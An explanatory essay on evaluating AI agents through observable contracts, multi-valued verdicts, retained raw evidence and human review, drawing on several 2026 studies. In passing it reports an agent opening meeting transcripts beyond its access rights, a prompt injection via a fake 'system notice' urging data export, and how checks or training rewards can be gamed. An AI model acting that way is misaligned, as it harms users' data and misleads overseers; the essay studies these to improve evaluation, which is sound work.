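A time limit matters most when the contract requires something to happen. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a confirmation that must follow every refund. While the agent is running, it could still send the confirmation, so the log can't yet show a breach. Their software treats the contract as broken if the session ends without the confirmation. By contrast, an agent breaks a ban on refunds before approval at a definite moment, so the software can block the call before any money moves.

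Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings must supply. Let *A* be the assumption that the approval service gives valid information, and *G* the guarantee that the agent stays within the approved limit. The contract is *A* → *G*, meaning that if *A* is true, *G* must be true. If the approval service gives false information, the implication holds whatever the agent does. The software reports a failed assumption separately, so that it isn't mistaken for good behaviour by the agent.

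### Observation contracts

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "observation contract" for a different idea. It means an item that a tool gives an agent and that the agent must use under certain conditions. For example, a signed web link may work for only ten minutes, and only if the agent passes it on unchanged. An agent that shortens the link or waits too long breaks the observation contract, even if it understood the task.

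An observable contract is a claim that an evaluator checks, and it can be about anything the evidence covers. A test author can write one for the signed link:

time of issue ≤ time of use < time of issue + lifetime, and link used = link issued

*CONTRACTBENCH* checks conditions of this kind with rules. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models it tested, succeeding in 77.8 per cent of its runs.

### Which verdicts carry over

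Replacing a property *P* with a contract *K* is useful only if the author knows how the two are related. *K* is sufficient for *P* if *P* holds whenever *K* does, and necessary for *P* if *P* can't hold without *K*.

| Relation of *K* to *P* | If *K* passes | If *K* fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient only | *P* holds | *P* remains open |
| Necessary only | *P* remains open | *P* does not hold |
| Both | *P* holds | *P* does not hold |
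| Neither | *P* remains open | *P* remains open |

In the terms that Barr and colleagues use for test oracles, a sufficient contract is sound and a necessary one is complete.

Suppose the property is that the assistant's replies leak none of its confidential instructions, and the contract is that a canary planted in those instructions doesn't appear in any reply. Meeting the contract is necessary for the property but not sufficient. A reply that contains the canary has copied confidential text, but a reply can also leak the instructions without containing it.

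Even the verdict that carries over depends on assumptions. A customer who obtained the canary from an earlier leak could paste it into a message and ask the assistant to repeat it. If the assistant did so, the contract would fail even though this conversation revealed nothing new. The developer can avoid this by changing the canary for each conversation or by excluding conversations in which the customer wrote it first.

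Adding more necessary contracts gives the developer more chances to find a violation. But even if all of them pass, the developer can't conclude that the property holds without also showing that together they are sufficient.

A contract that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the property can still be evidence of it if it passes more often when the property holds. The developer then has to measure its error rates against human labels, as with a model judge.

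### Four contracts for the shop

The four questions about the shop's transcript could become these contracts. The developer has to add some evidence to the record, including a log of which payment methods work, and make the assistant enter its diagnosis in a field called `cause`.

| Original claim | Contract | What a pass shows | What a fail shows | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer about the checkout was good. | If the payment log shows that cards are failing, the assistant sends a link to a working payment method before the conversation ends. | The customer got a link to a working method. | The customer got no such link. | Whether the method suits this customer, and whether the rest of the answer is true and clear |
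| The refusal was sincere. | If the assistant refuses a refund above 200 euros, no unapproved refund from this conversation enters the table within an hour. | This conversation led to no unapproved refund. | The assistant paid after refusing. | Whether its reason was true, and what it would do for the next customer |
| The replies did not reveal the instruction. | No reply in the conversation contains a random string planted beside the instruction. | The assistant did not copy the string. | The assistant copied confidential text. | Paraphrases, translations and what customers infer from behaviour |
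| The diagnosis was correct. | If `cause` is `certificate_expired`, the certificate on the gateway in use expired before the failed payment. | The certificate had expired. | The diagnosis was wrong. | Whether the expired certificate stopped the checkout |

If the contract for the refusal, the instruction or the diagnosis fails, the original claim is false, but if it passes, the claim may still be false. The contract for the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good answer, because an assistant could explain a bank transfer well without a link, or send the link with a false delivery date.

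In the original transcript, the assistant sent no payment link, so the contract for the answer would fail if the payment log showed the outage. The contract for the refusal would pass because the refunds table has no new row. The contract for the instruction would also pass if the developer had planted a string, even though the assistant's explanation let the customer guess the limit. The evaluator can't judge the diagnosis until someone logs the certificate's expiry date.

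The `cause` field makes the assistant choose from fixed terms, so the evaluator doesn't have to interpret its wording. But a correct diagnosis can now fail because the field is missing or empty. Flynt describes an earlier benchmark in which models identified the right security incident but, under looser instructions, left out the fields that the scoring program needed. The shop's assistant could explain the expired certificate correctly in its reply and still leave `cause` empty.

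### Contracts about the evidence behind an answer

In GroundEval, the framework that scored the agent's mistaken answer about a wiki page, contracts cover both an agent's answer and how the agent reached it. Software drafts a contract from an observed run of an agent doing the task, and a person corrects the draft because the run may have skipped a necessary check. The finished contract states what the agent must check and which documents it may use, but allows the steps in any order.

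Flynt divides the questions into three tracks:

| Track | Example | Weight of answer | Weight of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a report on this incident? | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known on 5 March that this customer might leave? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Would the report have come sooner if someone had resolved the incident earlier? | 0.50 | 0.50 |

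In the Silence track, an agent has to look in the expected places before it reports that something didn't happen. In the Perspective track, it may use only documents that the person could have opened at the time. If the agent answers "yes" about Morgan because of a report from 12 March, it may be right about the customer, but Morgan couldn't have seen that report. In the Counterfactual track, a cause and its effect must share an identifier, such as a ticket number, so two events that merely happened close together don't count.

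The overall score is:

score = (answer weight × answer score + path weight × path score) × (1 − *v*)²

Here *v* is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or time limits. If *v* is 0.5, the penalty reduces the score to a quarter.

The wiki-page answer that two model judges had rated highly received an answer score of 0.000 from GroundEval, a path score of 0.273 and an overall score of 0.191 (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273). A table in the paper lists the agent's coverage of the documents it was supposed to check as zero, but the path score equals 3/11, which would fit an agent that opened three of eleven such documents.

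In another case, the answer alone would not have revealed the agent's violations. The agent had to decide whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion recorded in a meeting transcript that her department couldn't open. It noticed that she had attended another meeting with the same colleagues, concluded that she had access to transcripts, and opened several itself. This counted as seven violations under the rules.

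The reported overall score of 0.230 for that run is 0.6 times the path score of 0.384, so the penalty for those violations seems to be missing. The averages for the whole track include it.

The results come from a few case studies and 96 questions about an invented company, all answered by one agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In two of the three tracks, the model's answers scored lower with access to the documents than without it. Flynt's cases show that rules can find failures invisible in the prose, but not how common those failures are. The rules also depend on what the software logs. If a developer puts a document straight into the prompt, the log of tool calls won't show that the agent used it.

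### Matching evidence to the right event

Evidence can be genuine but concern the wrong object. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a mechanical arm brings a phone near a payment terminal, and the phone should open an application. The phone stayed on its home screen, but the evaluator passed the step because it had checked a screenshot of the terminal.

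In that case, a rule could have selected the screenshot by device and step. The problem is harder when several payments share an identifier. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 2,304 claims that particular payments had succeeded, of which 772 were justified. To check each claim, an evaluator had to link records across five stages, from a phone touching a terminal to the phone's final screen, and unrelated payments often shared an identifier.

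The contract specified how to make the links:

1. Go through the records of the later stage in order of time.
2. Link each one to the most recent earlier record that has the same code and that no other record has used.
3. Start again with no records marked as used for the next pair of stages.
4. After making all the links, check whether the amount matches and the payment succeeded.

The order of these steps prevents an evaluator from choosing a record because it shows a success. In one simulated case, two touches shared a code, but one led to an approved payment and the other to a declined one. The model judge assigned the approved payment's record to the touch that led to the declined payment, and passed the claim.

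The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received all the records and the written rules but couldn't run code. In another condition, it also received the correct links. A rule-based solver made the links itself.

| Evaluator | False passes among 1,532 unjustified claims | Justified claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without explicit links | 160 | 76.3% |
| Judge with explicit links | 5 | 99.1% |
| Rule-based solver | 0 | 100% |

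Most of the improvement came from making the links explicit, since the judge did nearly as well as the solver once it had them. The solver's perfect score shows that it followed the contract, because the reference labels used the same matching rule. It doesn't show that real payment systems connect their records this way.

Liu and colleagues also tested 80 claims on real devices. A model read the screenshots, and rules then matched the evidence and determined the verdicts. This method passed all 27 justified claims and 3 of the other 53. A model judge that had the full written rules passed 2 of those 53, so this test doesn't show that the rule-based method was better than a well-informed judge.

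Two of the three false passes came from one run in which the initial set-up had failed but the later screens looked right. The reference labelers marked the claims as blocked, although their instructions didn't specify whether a failed set-up should override a correct screen. A contract's scope has to specify this, because a claim that a page appeared can be true even when a claim that the whole procedure worked is false.

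### Harm in actions and harm in words

Contracts about tool calls can work well even for problems that sound broad, if the harm usually shows in an action. Xiao and colleagues' software, ContrAgent, combines simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool or how much money it requested, into rules about a whole run. For example, a rule can forbid refunds that come before an approval or exceed 42 dollars. ContrAgent turns the rule into a small state machine that reads the log one event at a time and keeps track of what has happened.

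Xiao and colleagues tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent logs, 301 of them unsafe. Its F1 score was 91.8 per cent, with a precision of 97.0 and a recall of 87.0, which means it missed about 39 of the unsafe logs and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 270 safe ones. The human baseline is about 89 per cent.

The ContrAgent paper describes the missed cases as "semantic rather than procedural", meaning that the harm lay in what something meant, not in which tools the agent called. AgentAuditor, which uses a model judge, scored higher than ContrAgent. ContrAgent's contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so they might do worse on a risk not on that list.

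ContrAgent can also test an agent's text, but only by matching patterns. A contract that forbids the string "passport number" has the same interpretation gap as any other string match, however carefully its author states the trigger and time limit.

A test can instead use rules for actions and a model judge for words. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on agents that share an environment with a user. One of its rules reads the refund log and fails the agent if it paid anyone without verifying their identity, whatever it said in the conversation. A model judge checks the text for disclosures, because an agent can correctly refuse the refund and then reveal the customer's address in its reply.

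If a task uses both kinds of check, the agent passes only if it passes every one:

task score = action score × text score

Each score is 0 or 1, so safe actions can't make up for leaked data. Actions are checked deterministically, while the verdict on text is subject to the judge's error rate. Reporting the two scores separately would let readers see whether a failure was found by the deterministic check or by the judge.

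### When the contract is wrong

A contract can also give repeatable results while checking the wrong thing. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes software that checks work as one AI agent hands it to another. The software compares each handover with stored limits and terms, such as the largest discount a customer may receive. In one insurance case, an agent approved a payout of 1,310 euros when the correct amount was 810. A rule detected the difference and stopped the process before the payment.

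Maat can't detect a false statement unless it breaks an encoded rule. For example, an agent could invent the reason for a discount and still pass if the discount was within the limit.

The rules can also be wrong. In some insurance cases, the agent correctly rejected a claim and set the payout at 0 euros, but Maat stopped the work because the contract still contained the payout for a valid claim. In other workflows, Maat treated "no known allergies" as missing information and read transaction counts as tax rates.

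The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows tested. But three of the scoring programs had given full credit whenever Maat stopped a workflow early, even if nothing was wrong. Elina then read the records of all 94 stops and found that 35, or 37 per cent, were false alarms. The revised paper withdraws the claim.

In five of the six workflows, scores rose by 7.7 to 29.1 per cent in the trials where Maat either let the work finish or stopped it for a confirmed defect. This comparison favours Maat because it excludes false alarms. If false alarms count as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with Maat than without it.

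The opposite mistake, a rule that never reports a failure, is harder to notice. The rule may report none because the defect never occurred, an earlier check stopped the run, or the agent corrected the error itself. It may also be reading the wrong field. Before trusting a contract's passes, a developer should test it on a case that ought to fail. At the shop, the developer could add an unapproved refund of 350 euros to a test copy of the table and confirm that the refund contract fails.

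### When the contract takes the property's name

The main objection to observable contracts is that people forget the contract has replaced the original property. A developer who can't test sincerity writes a rule about the refunds table, calls it `refusal_sincere`, and puts the result on a dashboard. A manager then reads that 98 per cent of refusals were sincere, although the rule would also pass an agent that does nothing.

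Liu and colleagues found a check with this problem in a test of a payment terminal. The test required the final screenshot to contain a QR code. The software checked only that the terminal had produced a screenshot, so it recorded a pass even though the image showed a menu with no QR code. The result also carried a flag for human review, but someone counting passes could easily overlook the flag.

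A broad name can mislead even when the rules are accurate. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded runs of customer-service agents and counted a task as reliably completed only if all four attempts reached the right final state without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0 per cent in all three service areas, which might lead a reader to suppose that it had skipped identity checks or issued forbidden refunds.

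Between 97 and 99 per cent of its otherwise successful runs broke a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59, 26 and 19 per cent. The policies did forbid this behaviour, so counting it was correct. But a reader can't learn from the term "procedural compliance" which rule the agent broke, or how much it mattered.

The simplest remedy is to name each check after what it observes:

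| Name that claims too much | Name that describes the check |
|---|---|
| `answer_good` | `working_payment_link_sent` |
| `refusal_sincere` | `no_unapproved_refund_after_refusal` |
| `instruction_not_revealed` | `planted_string_absent` |
| `diagnosis_correct` | `certificate_expired_before_failure` |

The manager can then see that 98 per cent of the runs contained no unapproved refund, and can ask separately whether the refusals were sincere. The longer names look worse on a dashboard, but they make it harder to report a narrow result as a broad one.

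People can still work towards the check instead of the property, even when the check has a better name. If a release depends on `planted_string_absent`, a developer can pass by filtering the planted string out of every reply, while paraphrases still reach customers. This can also happen unintentionally if a contract serves as the reward in training, because the model learns whatever earns the reward.

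The shop can check for this by having people read a fresh sample of passing conversations after each major change. Suppose the pass rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, but the share of passing conversations that reveal the refund limit rises from 5 to 12 per cent. More customers are then learning the limit, even though the contract's score has improved.

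## Keeping the raw evidence for human review

People can reread a conversation only if somebody saved it. Suppose the shop stores only `planted_string_absent: pass`. If a developer suspects a month later that the assistant has been paraphrasing the refund limit, they will have no conversations to check.

Raw evidence is the unedited record of a run, stored apart from any score or summary derived from it. A model judge's reasons often quote the conversation, but they are not raw evidence, because the judge wrote them and the quotations can be false. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a format for evaluation records that checks such quotations against their source. In one test of an agent that assesses loan applications, a panel of model judges made 184 decisions. Of these, 43 rested only on a quotation that did not appear in the cited part of the conversation, which nobody could have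 discovered from the judges' reasons alone.

### What a reviewer will need

| Property | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Answer quality | The full conversation, the documents and tool results the assistant had, and the reference answer or rubric with its date |
| Sincere refusal | All tool calls and results, the refund tool's limit at the time, the refunds table before and after, and other conversations with the same request |
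| Paraphrased instructions | The exact system instructions in force, every reply, what the shop had already published about refunds, and replies from runs without the instruction |
| Correct diagnosis | The diagnosis as written, the logs and settings the assistant saw, the certificate's expiry date, the server's clock, and what engineers later found and how |

For all four properties, the shop should also keep the model's version and settings. It should keep the text of any rule used as an evaluator, and the version, prompt and unprocessed output of any model used as a judge.

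In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested a programming tutor that asks questions instead of giving answers. They recorded the names a university's servers used for the models, but those names don't identify fixed versions, so other researchers can't be sure they are running the same models.

The shop can recalculate a lost score by applying the rule to the log again, but running the assistant again may not reproduce a lost log. Once an engineer installs a new certificate, the server no longer shows when the old one expired. If a developer edits the system instructions without saving the old text, nobody can compare last month's replies with it. Setia and colleagues' judge missed deleted files because it had no file list from before the run.

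### Going back to the saved files

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested how well recorded passes hold up when someone returns to the evidence. They asked four questions about each pass:

1. Does the benchmark's own grading program give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
2. Do the values in the answer come from a computation or a permitted source in the log?
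3. Does the agent's final claim of success match the new grading result?
4. Do five repeated runs agree with one another?

The first three questions can be answered from saved files alone, but the fourth requires the agent to do the task again. Fixed rules produced every verdict, although a model judge first labelled some of the evidence. The researchers ran five agents on each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks.

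| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Left after re-grading | 50 | 156 |
| Left after also requiring stable results | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Re-grading removed 34 passes from Agents' Last Exam. The grading program gave 23 of them a lower result than before. The researchers couldn't verify the other 11, 10 of which belonged to tasks whose grading program doesn't run offline. In a few other runs, the agent had left no output to trace or the log was unusable, and the framework counts these runs as failures of the second check.

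The surviving evidence supports 19 of the passes, and some of the other 65 may also be genuine. Even a lower result on re-grading doesn't prove that the agent failed, since the saved files or the grading environment might differ from the originals.

GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task about genetic variants, and the grading program confirmed the score. But the log showed that the task's prompt had contained the answer, which the agent was required to work out. The agent passed only three of five repeated runs.

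The checks can also miss a faked answer even when it is in the log. Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had passed the second check. The checks caught 36 of 38 when the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written it. A script that prints a memorised number looks like a computation unless the reviewer reads the code.

One of the 19 surviving passes is also doubtful. Its original run got full marks, but all five repeats scored zero. The framework marked the result as stable because the repeats all had the same score.

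### What each piece of evidence can establish

EIO-Agents specifies which parts of a record can show what an agent did. A user's message can show that someone asked for an action, but not that the agent took it. A logged tool call can show that the agent made the call, and a tool's result counts as evidence only together with the call that produced it.

In the loan test, a user forwarded a fake "system notice" that told the agent to export data to an outside e-mail address. The agent replied that it had exported the data. Under Bousetouane's rules, the logged tool call establishes what the agent did, the reply helps a reviewer find the place in the log, and the notice is only context.

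The format labels a failure "proven" only if evidence of this kind supports it and either a rule or an identified person made the decision. If the rule detected something narrower than the behaviour in question, the same result must also recur in every repeat test. Even a unanimous panel of model judges can't prove a failure. At most, its verdict can send the agent to a person for review before release. Bousetouane works for the company that maintains the format. His three worked evaluations show that software can apply the rules, but they don't test whether the rules lead to better decisions.

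EIO-Agents also uses hashes to detect changes to stored records. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Suppose the shop hashes tonight's log and gives the hash to an outside auditor. If the log still produces the same hash next year, it almost certainly hasn't changed since the shop hashed it. But if the shop keeps the only copy of the hash beside the log, someone who edits the log can replace the hash too.

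A matching hash doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate. The log might contain the assistant's false claim that the certificate had expired, and the hash would still match. A match also doesn't show that an evaluator read the log correctly. Bousetouane likewise says that a successful check in his format doesn't establish that the evidence came from a real run or that a "proven" claim is true.

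### A failed run worth keeping

Gai and colleagues hashed their tutor's 2,215 responses before loading the expert scores of the learners' explanations. The tutor was not supposed to see those scores. The hashes can support their claim that nobody changed a response after seeing the scores, provided that readers trust the order of events.

Gai and colleagues also kept a run that had failed completely. A model judge was supposed to score 465 of the responses, but a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text) cut off every output before the judge had finished its verdict. They raised the limit to 768 tokens and ran the judge again on the same responses. This time the software could read all 465 verdicts.

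If the researchers had deleted the first run, readers could not have ruled out that it had produced unwelcome scores. The failed outputs contained no usable scores, so the researchers had a reason to repeat the run that was unrelated to the results. Outsiders still can't check everything, because the public files leave out the learners' original text and the unredacted logs.

### How to carry out the review

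To find out how often the planted-string check misses a paraphrase of the refund limit, the shop could organise a review like this:

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations that passed. A sample of failures could not reveal any false passes.
2. It hides the evaluator's verdict and the version of the assistant.
3. Two reviewers label each conversation separately, using a written definition of disclosure. They can also answer that the evidence isn't sufficient.
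4. A third person rereads the raw evidence where the two disagree, decides, and writes down the reason.

The shop should keep the first two reviewers' labels as well as the final ones, because the final labels alone don't show how often the reviewers disagreed. It should also choose its sampling method in advance. Gai and colleagues used a calculation on each record's identifier to select 93 of 443 records for their judge, so they couldn't pick the ones that favoured their tutor.

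Raters cannot always be fully blinded, because some scores require knowing which version produced a response. Three teaching assistants also rated some of the tutor's responses, and they saw the version so that they could score whether each response followed its assigned teaching strategy. Seeing it may have influenced their other scores.

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 60 conversations and find no disclosure. If 5 per cent of all passing conversations disclosed the limit, the chance of drawing 60 without one would be:

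0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

This is just under 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 5 per cent. For a sample with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, here 3/60. With 10,000 conversations a month, the result is still compatible with nearly 500 disclosures a month. One disclosure among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every disclosure. If they notice only half, the same 60 clean verdicts are compatible with a true rate of about 10 per cent.

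### Whether people settle the matter

Under EIO-Agents, an identified person's decision counts as proof when the right evidence supports it, but people can still misjudge the evidence they have.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two analysts then studied the ratings. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they meant that it lacked depth.

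In the last round, some questions were about things that didn't exist, such as a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues consider the list speculative and misleading, and none of the evaluators reported it. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, one evaluator gave the plan the lowest score for relevance, another a middling score and the third the highest.

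The study was small, and all the participants were academic researchers in communication technology. Oliveira and colleagues didn't vary length or references while holding everything else constant, so they can't show how much either one changed a score. Still, the participants were educated and knew they were looking for problems. A reviewer can reduce the risk by opening the references instead of just counting them, although non-experts may still miss false content that is written convincingly.

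Other disagreements remain even when nobody overlooks anything. In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built a tool that assesses whether add-ons for AI assistants handle personal data appropriately. A health-data add-on might, for example, send a user's questions to an outside company that the add-on's description never mentions. Three doctoral students judged 311 such operations without seeing the tool's verdicts.

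| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 83.4% | 0.478 |
| Tool with students | 83.2% | 0.346 |

The tool looks as reliable as another student when judged by percentage agreement, but its kappa is noticeably lower. Most operations were appropriate, so raters would often agree by chance. The averages imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 68 per cent agreement among the students and 74 per cent between the students and the tool.

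The students had the same evidence, so more logging might not have resolved their disagreement, which was partly about what a user should expect an add-on to do with personal data. Two reviewers at the shop could similarly agree on exactly what the assistant wrote about "a couple of hundred" and disagree about whether customers were entitled to know it. The shop has to decide that before the review.

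People agree much better on some narrower questions. In one of Sediqin and colleagues' checks, annotators read the last message of each of 50 runs and decided whether the agent had claimed success. They agreed on 48, with a kappa of 0.85. The teaching assistants who rated the programming tutor had a kappa of only 0.32 on the overall score, but 0.71 on whether a response gave the learner something useful to do. On some other questions, nearly all their scores were close to the maximum, which lowers kappa even when raters rarely differ by more than a point.

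### The costs of keeping everything

Careful review takes a lot of time. If reading a conversation with its log takes ten minutes, two reviewers need 20 hours for the shop's 60 conversations, plus the third person's time. Hurrying may make the labels worse. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' students each spent about two hours on their 311 operations, or about 23 seconds per operation, which leaves little time to study the code behind it. Oliveira and colleagues cut the number of questions from ten to six over their three rounds, partly because the evaluators found the work demanding.

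Logs also contain private data, such as customers' names, addresses and payment details. EIO-Agents stores a hash of what an agent sent to a tool instead of the text, and shortens and redacts quotations. This protects people, but a reviewer can't tell whether a reply revealed a customer's address if all addresses are redacted. A hash may also protect less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of e-mail addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

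An assistant's transcripts can contain confidential information even when its replies disclose none. Studies that Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues cite found that a model's reasoning and tool calls can expose information missing from its final answer. At the shop, the assistant might look up a customer's address to verify a caller's identity and correctly avoid reading it out. The log would still contain the address and the full refund instruction that the developer wanted to keep from customers, so anyone who can open the log could read both.

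Where the shop stores its logs therefore matters as much as what they contain. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues found an add-on for searching a user's browsing history that copied the whole history into a temporary folder. The add-on did not send the copy anywhere, but it never deleted it, and any other program on the computer could read it.

The shop can restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period, say 90 days. If a customer complains about something the assistant wrote after the logs are deleted, the shop may still have the verdict and the hash, but it can't reconstruct the conversation from them.

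## Recording a property as not evaluated

Once the shop has deleted a conversation, nobody can find out whether the assistant revealed the refund limit in it. The shop may never have had a way to check other properties, such as whether a refusal was sincere. If the dashboard offers only "pass" and "fail", a developer who enters either one claims something that nobody established.

The verdict "not evaluated" means that nobody made an admissible check of the property, so the report records neither a pass nor a fail. A check is admissible if it can distinguish cases where the property holds from cases where it doesn't, with an error rate that someone has measured or can bound. For example, searching a reply for "can't" is not an admissible check of whether a refusal is sincere.

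Several other verdicts are easy to confuse with this one. The examples come from the conversation about the failed checkout and the 350-euro refund.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | A check found that the condition holds. | The refunds table has no new row. |
| Fail | A check found that the condition does not hold. | The payment log shows that cards are failing, but the assistant sent no link to a working payment method. |
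| Not applicable | The condition does not concern this run. | The assistant must verify a customer's identity before it calls the refund tool, but it never called the tool. |
| Inconclusive | Someone completed a check, but the result does not settle the question. | Reviewers read the remark about "a couple of hundred" and could not agree on whether it discloses the limit. |
| Evidence unavailable | A planned check lacked the evidence it needed. | A rule should compare the certificate's expiry date with the time of the failed payment, but the log has no expiry date. |
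| Execution error | The evaluator broke down. | The program that compares the two copies of the refunds table ran out of memory. |
| Not evaluated | Nobody made an admissible check. | Nobody tested the refund tool's limit or repeated the request, so the refusal may or may not be sincere. |

The last four verdicts all leave the property undecided, but the developer may need to do something different for each: define disclosure more clearly, add a field to the log, run the program again or write a new test. A summary can count these cases together as long as the full report gives the reason for each.

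### Verdicts in older fields

Engineers who test communication systems have long used more than two verdicts. TTCN-3, a test language maintained by the European standards body ETSI, has five: `none`, `pass`, `inconc`, `fail` and `error`. A test starts at `none`. Its author assigns `inconc` when the outcome supports neither a pass nor a fail, for example because the network dropped a call before the phone under test had to respond. Only the test system can assign `error`, which it does when the test itself breaks down.

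During a test, the verdict can move only towards the end of that list. If one part of the test reports `pass` and another reports `inconc`, the whole test ends as `inconc`. However, a part that stays at `none` doesn't prevent an overall `pass`, so a tester who wants every part checked needs an additional rule.

XCCDF, a format for security checklists published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has separate results for `notapplicable`, `notchecked`, `unknown` and `error`. A tool reports `notchecked` if it didn't evaluate a rule, perhaps because the checklist contains no automatic check for it. A checklist can therefore include an instruction to lock the server room, and the tool will report it as `notchecked` rather than as passed or failed.

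The web standards organisation W3C makes a similar distinction in its Evaluation and Report Language (EARL), where `untested` means nobody carried out the test and `cantTell` means the outcome is unclear, often because an automatic test needs a person's judgement.

Runtime verification, in which a program monitors a system's events as they happen, has an exact definition of the third verdict. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed it for properties of runs that may continue forever. Given the events so far, the verdict is:

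- true, if the property holds however the run continues
- false, if the property fails however the run continues
- unknown, if the answer depends on how the run continues

This applies the same-record test to time, using possible futures instead of possible circumstances. A rule against unapproved refunds can evaluate to false but never to true, because another refund might still follow. A rule that a confirmation must follow every refund stays unknown unless a time limit sets when the run ends.

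### Alternative text for images

Web accessibility has the closest parallel to the four properties. Websites attach a short description, called alternative text, to their pictures, and screen readers read it aloud to blind users. *FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) gives checking for the presence of this text as an example of a low-level syntactic check. A program can easily find every picture without a description.

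Suppose the shop's photo of a chess set has the alternative text "A red kite with a long tail". The check passes because the text exists, but it doesn't establish that the text describes the picture. A blind customer who wants a kite may order the chess set.

Under the W3C test rule *Image has non-empty accessible name*, a page doesn't satisfy the accessibility guideline if any image fails. If every image passes, the stated outcome is that the page needs further testing. A non-empty name is necessary for good alternative text but not sufficient.

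A report can make this clear with two entries:

- `alt_text_present`: pass
- `alt_text_describes_picture`: not evaluated

If the developer later has an image-capable model judge compare the text with the photo, they can replace the second entry with the judge's verdict and report the judge's error rate. The shop can likewise record a pass for `planted_string_absent` and "not evaluated" for whether any reply paraphrased its system instructions.

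### What recent systems do when support is missing

The simplest policy is to count a missing result as a failure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on structural engineering tasks, such as building a computer model of a steel frame and calculating how it responds to loads. Each check ends as pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. The benchmark fixes in advance which checks apply to a task. If a check applies but its result is missing because the run timed out or left no usable log, the check stays in the denominator and counts as a failure.

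Under this policy, an agent can't improve its score by losing its log, or earn credit by doing nothing, as the agent with empty replies did in τ-bench. When an agent should hold back, it must also do something positive, such as asking for the missing information. The drawback is that the agent may be penalized for a fault it didn't cause. Qin and colleagues reran tests 88 times because of infrastructure problems, alongside 4,950 scored runs. The released records don't break the reruns down by cause, so readers can't check whether each one was justified.

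*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) allows only the verdicts "met" and "unmet". Its verifier searches an agent's log and files for evidence about each rubric criterion, and marks a criterion "unmet" if it is still unresolved when the search budget runs out. This makes sense if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because the agent then gains nothing from claims that the verifier can't confirm.

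The default seems to have caused few errors. The verifier disagreed with human labels on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and an exhausted budget was one of five causes that together explained 17 of those disagreements. But "unmet" can mean either a proven failure or an unfinished search. A developer who adopts this default should mark the verdicts it produces so that someone can revisit them.

A finer scale preserves that difference. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, use language models to check an agent's finished work against requirements derived from the task. Each check ends as "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed", where "failed" means that the check itself broke down. A fixed program then combines the results:

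- The work is "refuted" if conclusive evidence shows that it breaks a mandatory requirement.
- It is "verified" if every check holds.
- It is "partial" if some checks were unavailable and all the others hold.
- It is "unverified" in the remaining cases, for example if a check crashed.

Work supported only by the agent's own log also stays "unverified", and limited evidence earns at most "supported". Sun and colleagues conclude that "uncertainty therefore never becomes a pass". The study of phones and payment terminals had a similar rule against unsupported passes. Read literally, though, the formula rates work as "partial" even if every check was unavailable, which oddly places it above work for which one check crashed and the rest held.

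These rules prevent a pass when evidence is missing, but a run can still pass on bad evidence. On each of 36 command-line tasks, the system had to choose a successful run from five candidates, and it did so on 30. A tie for first place counted if it included a successful run, which helps a system with so few grades. In two of the six misses, the system marked a failed run as verified using checks that relied on what the agent had left behind. In two others, the decisive checks couldn't run.

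Fliti and colleagues judge whether a website stays accessible while someone uses it, for example whether keyboard users can always see which button they have reached. Each result is a pass, confirmed failure, probable violation, weak signal, insufficient evidence or not applicable. Before a model judges anything, a program checks that the log contains the right kind of evidence. If nobody pressed a key during the run, the result for the keyboard criterion is "incomplete", and the developer knows to add a test that uses the keyboard. If the page has no video, the captions criterion is not applicable.

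The system often marked results as incomplete when the criterion didn't apply. It marked 304 of 765 results as incomplete, and the researchers labeled 237 of those as not applicable.

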